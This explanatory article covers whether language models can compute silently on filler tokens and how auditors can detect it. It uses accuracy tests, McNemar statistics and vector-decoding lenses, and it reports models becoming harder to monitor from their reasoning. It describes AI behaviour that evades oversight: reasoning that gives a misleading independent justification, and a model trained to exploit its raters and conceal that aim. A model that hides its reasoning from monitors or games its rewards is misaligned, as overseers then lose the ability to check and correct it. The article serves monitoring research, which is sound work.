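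The results support the idea that it is hard for models to act silently on something they have to work out. But Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether a model failed to decode a hint or decoded it and didn't use it. They also didn't ask the models to conceal anything, so the results provide little evidence about models that are trying to conceal something.

They also found that different models need written reasoning for different tasks. On multiplication of large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. So a developer can't assume that a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning will force another to. Even when a model does need written reasoning, monitoring it can fail, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues.

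### How filler compares with written reasoning

Filler adds little compared with real reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason about the competition problems, using up to 12,000 tokens:

| Condition | Accuracy of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% |
| Filler to 300 | 51.0% |
| Written reasoning | 90.6% |

Filler thus provides about an eighth of the gain from reasoning. The true share could be slightly lower, because Greenblatt suspects at least 2% of the problems have errors, such as a wrong answer key, which would lower the score with reasoning. Filler provides a larger share of the gain on factual recall, where repeating "Let me think." gave Gemini 2.5 Flash most of the single-attempt gain from reasoning.

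Opus 4.5 can solve 51% of the problems with no readable reasoning. For someone relying on the text, that figure is more relevant than the six-point uplift, which leaves out the 45% of problems the model solves immediately, also without written reasoning.

In a synthetic test, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler also helped a model silently check a second condition in its instructions. They don't claim that filler would evade a monitor in a realistic setting.

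### Silent ability is rising

On Greenblatt's competition problems, accuracy without written reasoning or filler rose from 19.2% for Claude 3 Opus to 37.0% for Opus 4 and 45.2% for Opus 4.5. These models were released within two years of each other, and newer ones have improved much further.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning. These include problems that require an immediate numerical answer, which prevents the model from reasoning in its reply instead. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way, measured in the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let users switch Astra's reasoning off, but the model can still write little or nothing when reasoning is on.

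OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge Astra from its reasoning, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves it empty or nearly empty. In three of OpenAI's test environments, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning texts of similar length. The gap remained in two others, where something OpenAI had changed in the task influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

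Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told, for example, to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI says this ability has grown together with the ability to work silently, but is still investigating why.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and therefore thinks the risk of the model evading a monitor is largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, but it becomes less reassuring as the number of such tasks grows, which they warned about in 2025.

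Other developers describe a similar trend. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

Davies and Bearman also mention press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Looping would weaken the argument from serial depth, because running a block of 20 layers five times allows as many steps in a row as 100 ordinary layers. The model could do more computation between two written tokens, whether they were dots or words.

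### Why developers might want silent computation

Written reasoning is expensive because a model has to produce it one token at a time. Baherwani and colleagues explain that memory speed usually limits this process. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and its speed depends more on computing power. Computing power is improving faster than memory speed, so a model that did its work while reading filler in the prompt could become cheaper to run relative to one that writes out its reasoning. The saving would depend on how a company runs the model.

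They mention two other incentives. Competitors can train their own models on written reasoning but can't copy steps that never appear in the text. Developers also compare models on how well they answer without written reasoning, which directly rewards the ability to reason silently.

For now, filler is a poor way to get these benefits. It provides only a fraction of the gain from written reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen its effect through training but failed. The incentives apply more strongly to new architectures and to training that makes models better at answering immediately. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training can cut costs by shortening a model's reasoning without making that reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

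Developers also have reasons to keep reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman think most leading developers consider monitoring important, but each may hesitate to take on the burden without knowing that its competitors will too. They propose that companies regularly publish five indicators, such as how readable the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor compared with seeing only the model's actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of these, but not all five.

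Disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI's report on Astra drew heavy criticism, but the company had released the model anyway, citing tests in which Astra respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a limit, which the system card doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

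### Reading more than the text

Brauer and colleagues argue that pessimism about monitoring overlooks the model's internal vectors. They say that whether a model can be monitored depends on its full computational trace, including the vectors at every position, and not on the text alone. They recovered most of the intermediate numbers and names from the vectors at filler tokens without knowing the correct values in advance. OpenAI is also considering monitoring internal activity as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning.

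Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that break down into clear steps and to models that aren't trying to hide anything. An atomic number or a city has a name that can show up in the vectors, but an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single word. A model could also compute in ways their method can't read.

Their approach also requires access to the internal vectors. Developers have this for their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can get it for open ones such as DeepSeek V3. Someone who uses Claude, Gemini or GPT through a website sees only text and can't learn from a row of dots what the model computed.

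## How to detect computation on empty tokens

A reader can't tell from a row of dots whether the model is computing anything, so an auditor has to look for evidence in the model's answers or, with access to the weights, in its internal vectors.

### Tests that need only inputs and outputs

In the basic experiment, a model answers the same problems three times: with no filler, with filler before the question, and with filler after it. A gain that appears only with filler after the question suggests that the model uses the filler to process the question.

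Another check is to vary the amount of filler. If the extra positions cause the improvement, accuracy should rise with the first few and level off once the model has enough of them. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They measured filler in dots or counting numbers rather than in tokens. Each number takes two tokens in their set-up and each dot takes one, so 25 numbers give the model about twice as many positions as 25 dots. Baherwani and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting every filler to about the same number of tokens for each model.

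Testing many fillers makes false positives likely. If an auditor tries 17 useless fillers and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work, the chance that at least one does is 58%, assuming the tests are independent. It is safer to choose the best filler on one set of problems and measure its gain on a fresh set.

An auditor can also replace a model's written reasoning with filler of equal length, as in the tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If accuracy doesn't drop, the content of the reasoning wasn't necessary on those problems. If accuracy drops to the level of an immediate answer, either the content mattered or the model can't use that kind of filler. Reasoning about an unrelated problem would be a closer substitute than dots, but Baherwani and colleagues list natural reasoning text among the fillers they haven't tried.

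In one test, hidden work shows up in the answer. The model had to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product met a condition given in the system prompt, such as being odd. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "N/A" for 44.5% of the odd products, compared with 33.5% without it, and its accuracy on the other problems didn't fall. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8%, but its multiplication became much worse.

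The score covers only problems where "N/A" is correct, so a model can also raise it by writing "N/A" too often. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model can check the condition from their last digits without multiplying. Filler gave Opus 4.5 no significant gain on two harder conditions. A gain on a condition about one of the product's middle digits would be better evidence of a hidden multiplication.

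### Counting the answers that change

Filler can correct some answers and spoil others, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers with counting numbers as filler, 135 of its 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. Brauer and colleagues don't report how many changed from right to wrong, but their p-value of about 0.0005 implies roughly 83. Together with the accuracy of 21.1% without filler, this gives approximately the following counts:

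| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 234 | 83 |
| Wrong without filler | 135 | 1,048 |

McNemar's test uses only the 218 problems where the result changed. If filler made no difference to accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and we would expect about 109 of each. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

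$$\chi^2=\frac{(135-83)^2}{135+83}\approx 12.4$$

A value this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tries. If we treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,500 problems, the same gain would give a p-value of about 0.02. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it compares each problem with itself, so differences in difficulty between problems add less noise. Even so, if results changed between runs at this rate, an auditor would need roughly 950 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

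The net gain here is 52 answers, or 3.5 percentage points, but four times as many results changed. If 135 answers had become correct and another 135 had become wrong, the net gain would be zero and McNemar's test would show no difference. Some results would change between runs even without filler, because models usually pick their words partly at random. To find out whether filler affects individual answers, an auditor should compare the number of changes with the number between two runs without filler.

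These tests show that a model can use filler, but not whether it did so for a particular answer. About 234 of the answers in the table were right both with and without filler, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model used the filler for any of them. Even when filler doesn't improve accuracy, the model might use the dots to do work that it would otherwise have done at the answer position.

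### Decoding the dots without knowing the answer

The readings of DeepSeek V3's dots described earlier relied on knowing which numbers to look for. An auditor usually doesn't know this, so Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that starts from the vectors alone and needs no training.

One method is to record the model's vector at every filler position in every layer, then apply the logit lens in layers 30 to 60, where it is more reliable than in lower layers. This gives a probability for each of the about 129,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

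Some tokens, especially words from the prompt's format, score highly for every question. The third step removes these by subtracting each token's average probability over all the questions, separately for each layer and position. Suppose that at one dot the word "Answer" has a probability of 0.30 for every question, while "74" has 0.10 for the question about tungsten and 0.01 on average. After the subtraction, "Answer" has a score of 0 and "74" has 0.09.

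The fourth step adds up these differences over all layers and positions, so that a token with a weak but repeated signal can still rank highly. The score of token *w* for question *e* is

$$s_e(w)=\sum_{l,t}\Big(p_e^{(l,t)}(w)-\bar p^{(l,t)}(w)\Big)$$

where $p_e^{(l,t)}(w)$ is the token's probability at layer *l* and position *t*, and $\bar p^{(l,t)}(w)$ is its average over all questions. To save space, Brauer and colleagues keep only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position.

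Finally, a language model acting as a judge receives the 50 tokens with the highest totals and has to name the numbers or things the first model was working with. One list begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and also contains "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". The first model was probably adding the atomic numbers of neptunium, 93, and boron, 5. "Californ" fits because californium is element 98, their sum.

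The judge doesn't see the question or the model's answer, but its instructions specify whether to look for one number, two numbers or something else. An auditor might not have this information.

The table shows how often the top two candidates included the correct value or, for sums of two facts, both numbers. The Claude models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 served as judges.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
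|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations (middle variable) | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Without a judge, the method also found both numbers in 80.6% of cases for Kimi K2.5.

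These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and they are higher because two candidates were allowed. On the one-fact task, the top-ranked number was correct 63.4% of the time without a judge, and Sonnet's first guess was correct 83.7% of the time. When the method missed the fact, the number it ranked first was most often the one given in the question. The pipeline tends to find numbers from the calculation, but it doesn't show which role each one plays.

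### What the judge adds

A judge might guess well from the type of task alone. Brauer and colleagues tested this by giving the judge the token list from a different question. Sonnet's success rate on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts fell from 82.4% to zero, and the rates on other tasks were also close to zero. The judge therefore needs information from the vectors for the question itself.

Two further controls changed the lists for sums of two facts:

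| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

When given only numbers, the judge did about as well as a rule that takes the top two. It seems to use element names to decide which numbers matter. A judge added almost nothing on the equations, where the variables have nonsense names.

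Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from the numbers in the list instead of producing its own. The last row of the table only partly supports this. Sonnet still named both numbers in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's cases after they were replaced, and it may have recognised "boron" and supplied the 5 itself. A successful decoding therefore doesn't always show that the number was present at the dots, since the model may have stored only the element's name there.

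The subtraction step can also remove useful information. With ten dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's success rate on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts from 73.8% to 82.4%. But with ten counting numbers, it lowered the share of cases in which Haiku found both numbers among its top ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%, because the average then includes digits, so it subtracts them too. More importantly for an auditor, the step would also remove signs of a hidden aim present in every answer.

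### Other ways to read the vectors

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tests a similar method on text that a reader can see but not understand. Fang and Marks finetuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "France" becomes "Senapr". The model still answered in English. It correctly answered 72% of 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

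The logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, most reliably around layer 58. Fang and Marks kept the confident readings from that layer, dropped repeated words and had a small language model turn the rest into readable prose. For a question about the president in 1905, the readings included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany" in the order the reasoning mentioned them. A larger model compared the reconstructions with the true reasoning and rated them substantially similar.

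Ciphered text is easier to decode than dots because each written word corresponds to an English one, whereas a row of dots has no transcript to recover. The training also made decoding easier, since Fang and Marks made only a limited change to a model that already reasoned in English. They caution that a code developed through reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly.

They also built simple probes by recording the model's vector for a name such as "Sally Ride" and searching the ciphered reasoning for similar vectors. The similarity peaked where the text discussed that person. Such a probe takes little work to build, but the auditor must already have some idea what to look for. Probes that learn from labelled examples have the same limitation.

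The Jacobian lens, the corrected version of the logit lens mentioned earlier, covers the whole vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it as follows:

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_{l,t})\big)$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, and the average runs over 1,000 texts and over all positions *t'* from *t* onwards. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

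In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", the value of 3², and in higher layers "seven", the answer. The copied sentence doesn't depend on the arithmetic problem, so it is filler in the sense used here, although it looks like ordinary text.

The Jacobian lens didn't improve on the logit lens for DeepSeek V3's atomic numbers, but it did better at finding the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that rate its answers, and to conceal this. With the Jacobian lens, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's replies, even for unrelated questions. The logit lens showed neither. A later variant, *R-lens*, finds hidden intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in larger models,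 but not in the smallest ones.

All these methods show which information is present, but not how the model produced it. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes this as the difference between finding a program's variables and finding its algorithm.

To test whether the model uses the information, an auditor must change it. The transplants described earlier change everything stored at the dots. The Jacobian lens allows more specific changes because it associates each token with a direction in the vectors. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction as the model processed a question about the animal that spins webs, its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They worked poorly for number words, which makes them less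 useful for studying arithmetic.

| Method | Access needed | What the auditor needs in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without filler | Prompts and answers | Problems with known answers | Whether the model used filler for a given answer |
| Probe | Internal vectors | A concept to look for, often with labelled examples | Anything else the vectors contain |
| Brauer and colleagues' pipeline | Internal vectors and unembedding matrix | Many prompts in the same format | Content that is the same for every prompt |
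| Jacobian lens | Weights, to calculate $J_l$ once | A collection of ordinary texts | Ideas without a one-token name |
| Transplant | Ability to change the KV cache | A matching question with a different answer | What form the information takes |

### Where reading the vectors fails

Like the pipeline, the Jacobian lens produces single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so if it produces "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to work out the connection.

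Some computation doesn't appear in vocabulary readings. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines and broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. The Jacobian lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. They found the same pattern across 11 passages and suggest that routine tasks can bypass the kind of representation that the lens detects. A harmful behaviour might also bypass it if training had made that behaviour routine.

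Some evidence suggests that multi-step reasoning is more visible. The researchers split their vectors for unspoken intermediate facts into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the vectors' variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the first part, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. This suggests that the lens captures much of what matters on such questions, but nobody had trained these models to hide their reasoning from it.

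The amount of computation matters if a company wants to check every answer instead of a sample. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so processing a token takes roughly 37 billion multiplications. Applying the logit lens to one vector takes about 0.9 billion, because each of the vector's 7,168 numbers is multiplied by a weight for each of 129,000 tokens. Doing this in layers 30 to 60 takes about 29 billion, more than three quarters of what the model uses to process the token. Checking for only 100 chosen words would take less than a million multiplications per layer, but would miss all other words.

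*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes using the Jacobian lens at scale to flag transcripts for review. The researchers consider it a useful addition to other methods, but not sufficient for monitoring a model's intentions.

### A practical order of tests

Without access to the weights, an auditor can start by testing the three placements of filler on the same problems, count any replies that break the required format, and repeat the best setting on new problems. Replacing written reasoning with filler then shows how much the content of that reasoning contributes. If the model does well with filler, its text can leave out work it does on problems of that kind, and the auditor needs the developer's help to find out what that work was.

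When the weights are available, the same accuracy tests are still a quick way to find tasks worth examining. The next step is to run the pipeline on problems with known intermediate values, including the control with exchanged token lists, to learn how often it succeeds on that model. Its results on problems with unknown hidden steps are informative only after this check. Even if it finds nothing on those problems, the model may still have computed something that the pipeline can't detect.

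The decoded values also suggest which transplants to try. If the dots after a question seem to contain 74, the auditor can write a matching question about another element and swap only the vectors at the dots between the two questions. This tests for a specific answer, which accuracy scores can't do. The auditor should measure the change in the probability of the other question's answer, because a complete switch is rare even when the model uses the dots. Running the masking test described earlier on many problems then shows how much of the accuracy gain depends on work done at the dots.
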